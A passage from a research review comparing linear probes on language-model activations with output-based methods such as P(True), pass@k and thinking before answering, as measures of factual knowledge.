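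Gekhman and colleagues trained their linear probe on 2,000 questions of the same four types, using only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question came with that correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions so that the probe could not learn the test facts from the training labels.

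### What each rule scored

The probe can also be used as a decoding rule, by selecting the sampled answer with the highest probe score. All the rules below use the same prompt, and the last column is the accuracy of the answers selected this way minus the accuracy of that row's rule.

| Rule | Llama 3 8B, % | Mistral 7B, % | Gemma 2 9B, % | Average, % | Probe's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
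| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Highest P(a \| q) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 1.4 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 | – |

The probe's advantage is 10.4 points when the model is scored on one random sample, 2.5 points when it is scored on its greedy answer, and 1.4 points when it is scored on the sampled answer with the highest P(a | q). Choosing by P(a | q) therefore removes 86% of the largest gap without access to the activations. Greedy decoding, which experimenters usually use anyway, accounts for most of that reduction, and choosing by P(a | q) removes a little under half of the remaining gap.

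Majority voting and P(a | q) give nearly the same accuracy, 22.0% and 22.3%, as we would expect if both tend to pick the model's most probable answer. Gekhman and colleagues point out that P(a | q) beats greedy decoding, so greedy decoding sometimes misses the most probable answer even when the answers are short names.

The remaining lead of 1.4 points amounts to about 24 questions per model. For Gemma it is half a point, or about nine questions. The published significance tests compare each rule with greedy decoding, so they don't establish that the probe beats P(a | q) in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to verify each candidate answer, and the verification scores ranked answers better than P(a | q) did. Choosing the answer with the highest verification score would therefore probably have been a stronger rule to compare with the probe, but the paper doesn't report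 its accuracy.

The accuracies are low partly because many of the questions ask about obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues also discarded the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, because they had no wrong answer to compare with the correct ones. If the accuracy figures also exclude these questions, each model's greedy accuracy on all the questions would be about six points higher, and the gaps slightly smaller.

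Choosing among samples has a limit that more sampling cannot lift. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes this point about any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a share p of a model's samples is correct, and the checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If we sample until the checker accepts something, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the accepted answer is correct:

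pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

If 5% of sampled answers are correct, and a probe accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about 32% of the answers it accepts will be correct on average, whether we draw ten samples or a million. The probe in *Inside-Out* has the same problem on questions where the model rarely gives the right answer, because it has hundreds of wrong samples to reject.

### Ranking every candidate with K

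Accuracy depends only on the answer that a rule puts first. Gekhman and colleagues wanted a measure of knowledge that takes account of all the candidate answers and doesn't depend on a threshold. For each question they pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one, and define K as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs).

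S can be any scoring method, such as P(a | q) or the probe's output. Random scores give a K of about 0.5. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually pools the answers to all questions, so a probe can raise it by detecting which questions the model tends to answer correctly. K compares only answers to the same question, which rules this out and makes K a better test of whether a probe can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

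Gekhman and colleagues calculate K for the probe and for three scores that use only the model's output probabilities: P(a | q), its length-normalised version, and P(True). For P(True), the experimenter shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. In *Inside-Out* the model had to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and P(True) is the probability of "A" when only those two letters are allowed.

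One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(a \| q) | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
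| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers give eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. P(a | q) ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of the incorrect answers, so K is 3/8. P(True) does much better because it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" for the top score, though the tied pair doesn't count toward K. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

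The example also shows that the comparison depends on the measure. Every probe score is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the probe would call all six answers wrong and be right about four of them. P(True) with the same cut-off would also be right about four, since it accepts both Volvo answers and two of the BMW ones. The two methods therefore have the same accuracy per answer, but the probe has a much higher K.

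For every combination of the four question types and three models, the probe had a higher average K than any of the three output-based scores, and every difference was statistically significant. P(True) was the best output-based score in all twelve cases. The probe's average K was higher than P(True)'s by 14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma, and 40% on average across the three models.

These percentages are relative, not gaps in points. If P(True) had a K of 0.50, for example, a 57% lead would put the probe at about 0.79. The 40% average is also unrelated to the "40%" gap in *Inference-Time Intervention*.

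Gemma had the largest relative gap in K, but choosing answers by probe raised its accuracy by only half a point over choosing by P(a | q). K and accuracy can diverge this much partly because K counts each distinct answer once, so an answer that the model gives 700 times has the same weight as one it gives once. A probe can therefore raise K a lot by ordering rare wrong answers correctly, without changing which answer it ranks first. K also includes the reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand, which a decoding rule could not choose because the model never produced them.

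Adding those answers particularly disadvantages P(a | q). A correct answer missing from 1,000 samples must have a very low probability, so P(a | q) will nearly always rank it below the common wrong answers. P(True) and the probe don't have this problem, so P(True) is the fairer baseline for the probe.

### Whether P(True) had a fair chance

Gekhman and colleagues report one P(True) prompt with no worked examples. They also tried asking the models to state a probability or a score on scales up to 10 or 100, but dropped these methods because they performed poorly. They tried several versions of the prompt that produced the answers until the models reliably named the right kind of thing, such as a person for "married to". They say they didn't optimise this prompt and that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better.

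A threshold error can't explain the probe's lead over P(True) in *Inside-Out*. Ranking answers by P(True) is the same as ranking them by the margin between "A" and "B", and K ignores any constant bias towards "A". The probe beat P(True) by 14% to 57%, even though P(True) is a margin of the kind Villuri and colleagues recommend. They take the strong margins in their logic experiments as evidence that most of what earlier studies, including *Inside-Out*, called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. But they tested only synthetic tasks, so their result doesn't carry over to the factual questions in *Inside-Out*.

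The prompt is a more plausible weakness, because a different prompt can change the ranking. In the Volvo example, four of the six answers have a P(True) above 0.92, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The models also had to match the letters "A" and "B" to the two verdicts, which Qwen3-4B did very badly on the logic questions. Swapping the letters and averaging the two scores would have been an easy test. The probe, meanwhile, learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, although 1,000 worked almost as well.

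No published work appears to have rerun the experiment with several P(True) prompts or with worked examples. In the closest test, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026, *LUMOS*) asked models to check their own answers with and without five examples in the prompt. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public, and wrote multiple-choice questions about facts they had found in that data. The table shows the results for facts from academic papers.

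| Model | Accuracy on the questions, % | Self-check, no examples, % right | Self-check, five examples, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.5 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 79.8 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

The examples made almost no difference here, and changed scores by less than five points on the other question sets. But these scores don't show whether the examples improved the ranking. The 7B model would have scored 24.5% by always calling its answers wrong, and the 32B model would have scored 83.0% by always calling its answers right. Both models scored so close to these figures that their scores may mostly reflect a bias towards one verdict. Tillman and Mossing's test on SimpleQA did measure ranking, and examples didn't help there either.

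Ye and colleagues also report a gap on rare facts, with 84% for the probe and 54% for the model's behaviour, which they say narrows as models grow. The 84% is an average probe score, not the share of answers the probe classifies correctly, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a probe–generation gap. The main value of their work as a follow-up to *Inside-Out* is that they control the training data and so know that the models saw these facts, whereas a wrong answer in *Inside-Out* may concern a fact the model never learned.

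### Answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could get these questions right. But when Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions. They conclude that a model can know a fact perfectly and still practically never generate it.

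When Gekhman and colleagues also required the reference answer to have a P(a | q) below 0.01, 7.2% of questions still met all the conditions, a slightly lower rate than without this requirement. More samples would be unlikely to help much. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

If the probe chooses from the samples plus the reference answer, its accuracy rises from 23.7% to 32.0%. This 8.3-point gain is the part of the gap that none of the decoding rules could close. The gain is 9.1 points for Llama, 11.9 for Mistral and 3.9 for Gemma.

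It is hard to say how much of this is hidden knowledge. The probe succeeds on 9 of the 56 questions (16%) where the model never gave a correct answer, and some of those successes could be chance. Random scores would put the reference answer first 9% of the time if the list had ten distinct wrong answers, and 1% of the time if it had 100. The number of distinct answers varies between questions, so the chance level has to be calculated for each question.

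The probe may also have learned to recognise the form of a reference answer. In training, every correct answer was a greedy answer that exactly matched the Wikidata reference, and every wrong answer was a high-temperature sample, which is more likely to be odd or malformed. A probe could separate the two partly by how clean the name is. In the test, the added answer was a clean Wikidata name, while some sampled answers included extra text, such as a remark about Greek mythology after the name "Helen". Gekhman and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the text of the question and answer. That control would be worth running here, because Villuri and colleagues found that such a baseline matched or beat their probes on generated logic conclusions.

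A model can judge an answer correct even if it never generates that answer. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, but its P(True) of 0.980 tied for the highest score. A user who asked whether Volvo Buses was right would have got a "yes". They would also have got a "yes" for BMW, so the model's verdict would not have been much use. The 1,000 samples are the basis for the claim that the model can't generate the answer, but the claim that the knowledge is hidden from all its outputs rests on the probe's lead over P(True).

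Those samples all used one prompt and the original wording of each question. K is defined as an average over every way of phrasing the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one to limit computation. Experiments on LAMA by Jiang and colleagues showed that a different wording can make a model recall a fact it otherwise misses, so some of the answers that never appeared might have appeared under another prompt.

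### pass@k and lucky guesses

Pass@k, also called coverage, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the questions. With k = 1, it is the accuracy of a single random sample.

The usual way to estimate it starts from a larger number of samples, N. If c of them are correct, the chance that k of them drawn without replacement include at least one correct answer is

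pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance of drawing k wrong answers. In the Volvo example, the model gives "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so about 12 of 1,000 samples should be correct. That makes pass@1 1.2%, pass@10 about 11%, pass@100 about 72% and pass@1000 100%. The model gives the wrong answer "BMW" more than three quarters of the time throughout.

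The average pass@1000 in *Inside-Out*, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, is 44.3%. That is 20.6 points above the accuracy of the probe's choices, and 12.3 points above the probe even when the reference answer is on its list. By this measure, the gap between the probe and the generated answers reverses. But pass@k assumes somebody with the answer key picks out the correct sample, as does the "any prompt" score on LAMA. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the extra correct answers are guesses.

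Very weak models can reach a high pass@k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, keeps growing with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of problems in the MATH benchmark with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Taking many samples is useful in programming, where tests can pick out a correct program, but a factual question has no such test.

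Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much of this growth guessing could explain. Their guesser ignores the question. It lists the k most common answers in the training set, and it passes if the correct answer is on the list. They then rescaled the model's coverage:

(model's coverage − guesser's coverage) / (1 − guesser's coverage).

This has the same form as the standard correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. On MATH, all the Pythia models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues also read ten correct answers by the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and found wrong reasoning in nine. Llama 3 70B did much better, with a pass@1000 of 97% against 73% for the list. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list already reached 91%.

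They ran the same comparison on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, the source of the questions in *Inside-Out*. For large k, the list beat all the models they tested, including Gemma 2 9B. The test covered all 24 question types in the dataset, some of which have few possible answers. Questions about an athlete's position have only 52 distinct training answers, compared with 9,608 for questions about the name of someone's child. For the types with the most distinct answers, including the name of a person's spouse, repeated sampling beat the list.

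*Inside-Out* uses four question types, including spouses, that Gekhman and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to guess. Guessing from a list of common answers should therefore inflate pass@1000 on these types less than it inflates scores on the whole dataset. It could still help with record labels and manufacturers, where a few large companies account for many of the answers. Running the list baseline separately for each type would show how much it helps.

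Lucky guesses matter less when a model is compared with itself under two settings. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison and found that letting a model think before answering raises its pass@k on the same four types of question.

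## Chain-of-thought and thinking before the answer

Under all the decoding rules in the last section, the model answers as soon as it has read the question. A model can also write some text first, either because the prompt asks for chain-of-thought or because its developer trained it to produce "thinking" before each reply. This obviously helps with arithmetic, since the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. It is less obvious why it would help with a question that has no intermediate steps, such as who wrote a particular book.

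Several studies in 2026 found that thinking before answering raises accuracy on such questions, by almost 15 points for one model. Nearly all the generation accuracies in this literature come from models that answered immediately, so they may understate how accurately the same models can answer.

### The same model with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Users can turn thinking on or off in all three, so the same weights produce the answers with and without thinking. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, split evenly among the four question types in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they drew 100 answers with thinking on and 100 with it off, all without web search, and computed pass@k for each condition.

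Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap often grew with k. On SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B. If thinking only made a model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, the gap should close as k grows, because 100 attempts would produce those answers anyway. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out correct answers that the model would otherwise practically never give.

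The sampling settings weaken this argument for Qwen3-32B. Following Alibaba's recommendations, the researchers used a top-p of 0.95 with thinking and 0.8 without. Top-p limits each draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches the chosen value. At 0.8, an answer that starts with an improbable word may never appear in any number of samples, so the setting could lower pass@100 without thinking. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers used identical settings in both conditions, which makes its results better evidence.

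To summarise each pair of curves in one number, Gekhman and colleagues took the relative gain from thinking at each k and averaged these gains with weight k:

Ω = Σ k · [(pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k,

where both sums run from 1 to 100. Values of k above 50 carry three quarters of the weight. Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the least capable of the three models, and higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. The researchers infer that weaker models have more knowledge they can't easily reach. The formula may also produce some of this pattern, because it counts a rise from 10% to 20% as a 100% gain and a rise from 50% to 60% as only 20%.

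Breaking a question into parts does not seem to explain the gains. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one step, and the benchmark labels those that need several steps or some reasoning. Thinking did not clearly help more on the labelled questions, though there were few of them and the confidence intervals were wide. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval for these questions included zero.

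### Filler text

Thinking might help just by giving the model more computation. The model runs all its layers again for every extra token, and later tokens can use the results. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt per question | SimpleQA-Verified, % correct | EntityQuestions, % correct |
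|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler as long as the original thinking | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Normal thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Normal thinking that mentions facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Normal thinking with only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Meaningless filler recovered 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained by normal thinking on SimpleQA-Verified, and 9.7 of the 11.2 points on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the last three rows leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. Filler of any length fell short of normal thinking across the whole range of k.

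A model might also do better in thinking mode for reasons unrelated to computation, for example if its training included more examples in that mode. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues also ran thinking mode with a single "Let me think." Longer filler consistently did better, so length itself matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit increased only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

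One question asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and correctly answered 2018 with thinking, although its thinking had only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. The model also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single sentence. It could have switched to a neighbouring year by chance, so the averages are stronger evidence than this example.

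The filler result suggests that some wrong answers come from too little computation rather than missing information. An experimenter who forces an immediate answer would count these as failures to express knowledge, even though the model would get many of them right after a few hundred meaningless tokens.

### Related facts, true and invented

The models' thinking on these questions consists mostly of candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search, and rarely includes a step-by-step derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts themselves make the answer easier to retrieve, and called this effect factual priming.

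To test it, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed any fact that repeated the question or gave away the answer, then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts as extra context with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. It did better still when the researchers put the facts in place of the thinking, with thinking mode on, and on EntityQuestions it matched normal thinking with far less text.

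Some of the remaining facts may have given the answer away, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but was still well above that of filler. The ordinary filter also removed statements that committed the model to a wrong answer, which may have made the lists more useful than the original thinking.

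In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without thinking, it named Jitari Malla. In its thinking, it listed all ten kings, and when the researchers gave it that list without the entry that identified the tenth, it correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The other facts helped, but the model may have answered by continuing the list, which is not quite the same as recalling an isolated fact.

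A model can also make up facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with Gemini 2.5 Flash and web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the overall difference exaggerates the harm. To control for this, the researchers compared thinking that contained false facts with thinking that contained correct facts within each question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. They fitted a line predicting the success rate with false facts from the success rate with correct facts, and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They interpret a slope below one as evidence of harm. But sampling noise in rates based on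 as few as ten answers would also pull the slope below one, so the average difference within questions would be better evidence.

The last two rows of the table show the accuracy that would result from keeping only thinking that mentions facts, or only thinking whose facts are all correct. The second filter adds 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. But it uses a web search to check the facts, so these gains don't belong in a behavioural baseline for the model alone.

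### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

*Thinking to Recall* doesn't test whether the model had stored a fact before it started thinking. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile to test this using only the model's outputs. The title contrasts knowledge a model lacks with knowledge it has but can't reach.

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Two of the ten test whether the model has encoded the fact, by recreating a context in which the fact may have appeared in training. One gives the model the article's text up to just before the answer and has the model continue it. The other gives the same passage with the last sentence replaced by a direct question. The passages average 116 words.

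Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without that context. Two are different wordings of a question in the same direction as the article, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two are different wordings of the reverse question, for example which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

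For each question, Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers and calculated

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

leaving out the few answers that they could not grade clearly. A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, always without thinking. The model counts as knowing a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions, and the researchers measured this both with and without thinking.

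Researchers tested 13 models, ranging from Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models could not recall 25–33% of the facts according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section. With thinking, they still could not recall 11–12%.

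The two definitions create some of this difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99% of the facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. The gap would be 33 points even though the model does equally well on every test. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. Comparing encoding and recall under the same rule would still be more informative.

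This problem affects the comparisons between types of fact less, because they apply the same rule to both types. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of five points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The much smaller Gemma 3 models were missing more of the facts. The one-billion-parameter version had failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version 23%.

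Reversed questions were also harder to answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but have more difficulty retrieving it in reverse. But a weak association could be enough to produce the multiple-choice result.

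The researchers found no significant effect of rewording in 104 comparisons between questions that closely followed the article's text and more natural wordings. Jiang and colleagues found large effects with BERT, and the results may differ because newer models handle questions in many forms. These comparisons were of overall score distributions, so a new wording could still help with some facts and hurt with others.

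In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it. The gains were largest where immediate recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two. The models' answers to the same question also became more consistently correct, so thinking does not help mainly by producing more varied guesses.

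Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, a model may be able to state knowledge that seems available only in its activations. Their results support this for facts in WikiProfile, since the strongest models wrote nearly all of them when given the original passage. The results are weaker evidence about *Inside-Out*, which used smaller models and more obscure facts, some of which those models may never have learned.

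### A "think step by step" cue

Models that think by default may still think less than they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. They tested the models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions without documents or search, and on MATH for comparison. They also tested the open models with their reasoning forced to be empty.

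For the recall datasets, a second model extracted one answer from each response, and the response counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer.

| Model | TriviaQA: empty reasoning / default / with cue, % | Natural Questions: empty reasoning / default / with cue, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 / 12.7 / 12.8 | 6.8 / 7.4 / 7.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 / 55.1 / 56.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 / 28.7 |
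| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 / 60.1 / 61.2 | 24.6 / 30.7 / 32.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – / 90.8 / 91.5 | – / 57.0 / 58.1 |

Forcing the reasoning to be empty lowered the open models' scores by 6.9 points on average. The cue phrase raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, although all eight differences were positive and four were statistically significant. An experimenter who has already turned thinking on can expect little further gain from the phrase.

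Ma and Hewitt see the small gain as a sign that developers have trained these models to reason well about mathematics but not about recall. On MATH, the cue slightly lowered accuracy for the three open models but raised GPT-5.2's from 90.4% to 91.6%. That gain is as large as the one on Natural Questions, so the contrast between mathematics and recall doesn't hold for the strongest model they tested.

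They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct TriviaQA answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which was not in the training data. Exact matches with the reference rose much more on TriviaQA, from 36.5% to 63.6%, mostly because the model learned to state its answer in the expected form. The reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and often just gave the correct answer sooner. Training changes the weights, so these scores can't serve as a baseline for a probe on the original model.

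### Recall or inference

A model that thinks before answering may work out an answer that it never stored. For example, a model that hasn't learned which language a certain poet wrote in, but knows that she was born in Lisbon and spent her life there, can infer that she probably wrote in Portuguese. This correct answer doesn't show that the model had stored the fact, and a probe that reads the question's activations might not detect it.

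WikiProfile gives a rough measure of how often this happens. Thinking led to correct answers on 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, compared with 40–65% of those it had encoded but could not recall directly. If a model infers or guesses encoded facts at the same rate as unencoded ones, most of the encoded facts it recovered by thinking came from recall.

That assumption may not hold. A model that has encoded a fact has probably also encoded more about the same subject, which would make inference easier. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but think recall is the simpler explanation because each question concerns a single fact. Their estimate could also err in the other direction, since the model may have encoded some facts that failed both encoding tests. In the strongest models, only 2–5% of facts were unencoded, so correct answers about those facts make up at most about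 1% of the benchmark.

The distinction between stored and computed answers is easier to see in mathematics. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, stopped Qwen3-32B after the first 10% of its thinking on 500 competition problems, then either forced an immediate answer or let the model continue freely eight times. At least six of the eight continuations reached the correct answer on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations correctly gave −50, while the forced answer was 50.

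Wang and Zhu say that the models know the answer before they can say it. But a free continuation gives the model time to finish the calculation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model already knew it at the 10% mark. The result is still a useful warning that cutting the reasoning short can make a model look much worse than it is, which the researchers found with five different phrases for forcing an answer.

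### Probes on models that reason

The three recall studies show that models can produce more correct answers than their immediate replies suggest, but none of them trained a probe, so they don't show that this closes a probe–generation gap. A probe might also find more information after the model has thought, in which case both scores would rise and the gap could stay the same. Researchers could test this on Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and the Gemma 3 models, which have open weights, but outside researchers can't read the activations of Gemini or GPT-5.

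*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe on Qwen3-4B with and without thinking and concludes that thinking widens the gap. The task is arithmetic in two to four steps, and for some problems the experimenters replace one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong number. A linear probe predicts whether the conversation contains a planted error.

| Qwen3-4B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
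| Probe's AUROC for detecting a planted error | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Correct final answers, no planted error | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Correct final answers, planted error | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Average length of output, planted error | 18.4 tokens | 89.5 tokens |

The model's arithmetic accuracy dropped surprisingly far with thinking enabled, probably because the outputs ended too soon. Wang and Zhu measured an average of 2,881 tokens for Qwen3-8B when it used thinking on harder mathematics problems, while the outputs here averaged 89.5. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* gives no token limit, but a low one would have stopped many outputs before the final answer. The sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, in which case 1.2% is one correct answer.

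The probe's steady score is also less informative than it looks. According to the method section, the activations come from the prompt, which the model processes before it starts to think. The prompt differs between the two modes only in its template, so we would expect almost the same AUROC whatever the model wrote afterwards.

Also, the probe detects a planted error in the conversation, not whether the final answer is correct. Its score was no better than chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53 across five model configurations. The experiment therefore can't show whether thinking helps a model express a correct answer that its activations already contain.

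Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, come closer to the comparison we need. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, and varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for. One prompt asked for only the final answer, another for a single sentence of reasoning first, and a third for step-by-step thinking. They kept built-in thinking off throughout. The main test used Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on ARC and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

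Asking for reasoning did not lower the models' accuracy, but it often made the probes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The one-sentence prompt was generally the worst for the probes. With longer reasoning, the probes recovered part of the loss and sometimes did as well as or better than they did with direct answering. Srey and colleagues found a similar pattern on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need some inference. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemma's accuracy and its probes both improved with reasoning.

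A reasoning prompt can shrink the measured gap by weakening the probe, even if the model's answers are no more accurate. Comparisons of gaps with and without reasoning therefore need to report the probe's score and the model's accuracy in each condition. The probe's task also changes between conditions, because the probe predicts whether the model's answer is right and reasoning can change that answer. If reasoning corrects the easy mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to detect, and the probe's AUROC could fall even if the activations contain as much information as before.

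Srey and colleagues suspected that long reasoning dilutes the signal, because many of their probes average activations over all the tokens the model wrote. They tried removing sentences that did not contribute to the reasoning, and averaging over only the reasoning tokens or only the answer tokens. These changes had mixed effects. Using only the answer tokens helped some probes on hidden activations but badly hurt several that used output probabilities, so dilution is at best part of the explanation.

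These results are also noisy. The experiments on reasoning prompts used a single random seed, and most datasets had about 1,000 questions, with a fifth held out for testing. If a model answers 40 of 200 test questions wrongly, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so small differences between prompts could easily be due to chance.

The study doesn't show how reasoning affects factual recall. Srey and colleagues also used TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which ask for short factual answers, but only with prompts that requested the final answer alone. Running the three reasoning prompts on those datasets would show how the probe's score and the model's accuracy change with reasoning on the same questions.

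Such a test would also have to separate what the model computed internally from what it wrote down. After a chain-of-thought, the activations contain information about the text the model just produced, including any candidate answers and expressions of doubt, so a probe could score well by picking up information that is already visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues argue that an experimenter can't establish that a model knows more than it shows while the model is free to write out its reasoning. One partial remedy is to credit the probe only with what it adds to a text-only baseline. Another is to read the activations at the end of the question, before any reasoning, but then the probe misses the extra computation that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash even when the text was only filler.

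## What counts as a fair behavioural baseline

Better prompts, fitted thresholds, other decoding rules and reasoning before the answer can all raise a model's measured accuracy. The claim being tested determines which of them belong in a comparison with a probe. To show that a probe could catch errors in the answers users get, a researcher only needs the prompts users would write. To show that no output could reveal what the activations contain, the researcher has to search hard for an output that does. Either way, the amount of supervision the probe received matters, since it may have been trained on thousands of labels.

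### What a supervised probe receives

A zero-shot prompt gives the model only a question, while a probe gets much more help before testing. The model could be given nearly all of that help too.

| Help the probe receives | How to give the model's outputs the same help |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, often thousands | Put some in the prompt, use them to choose between prompts, or fine-tune on them |
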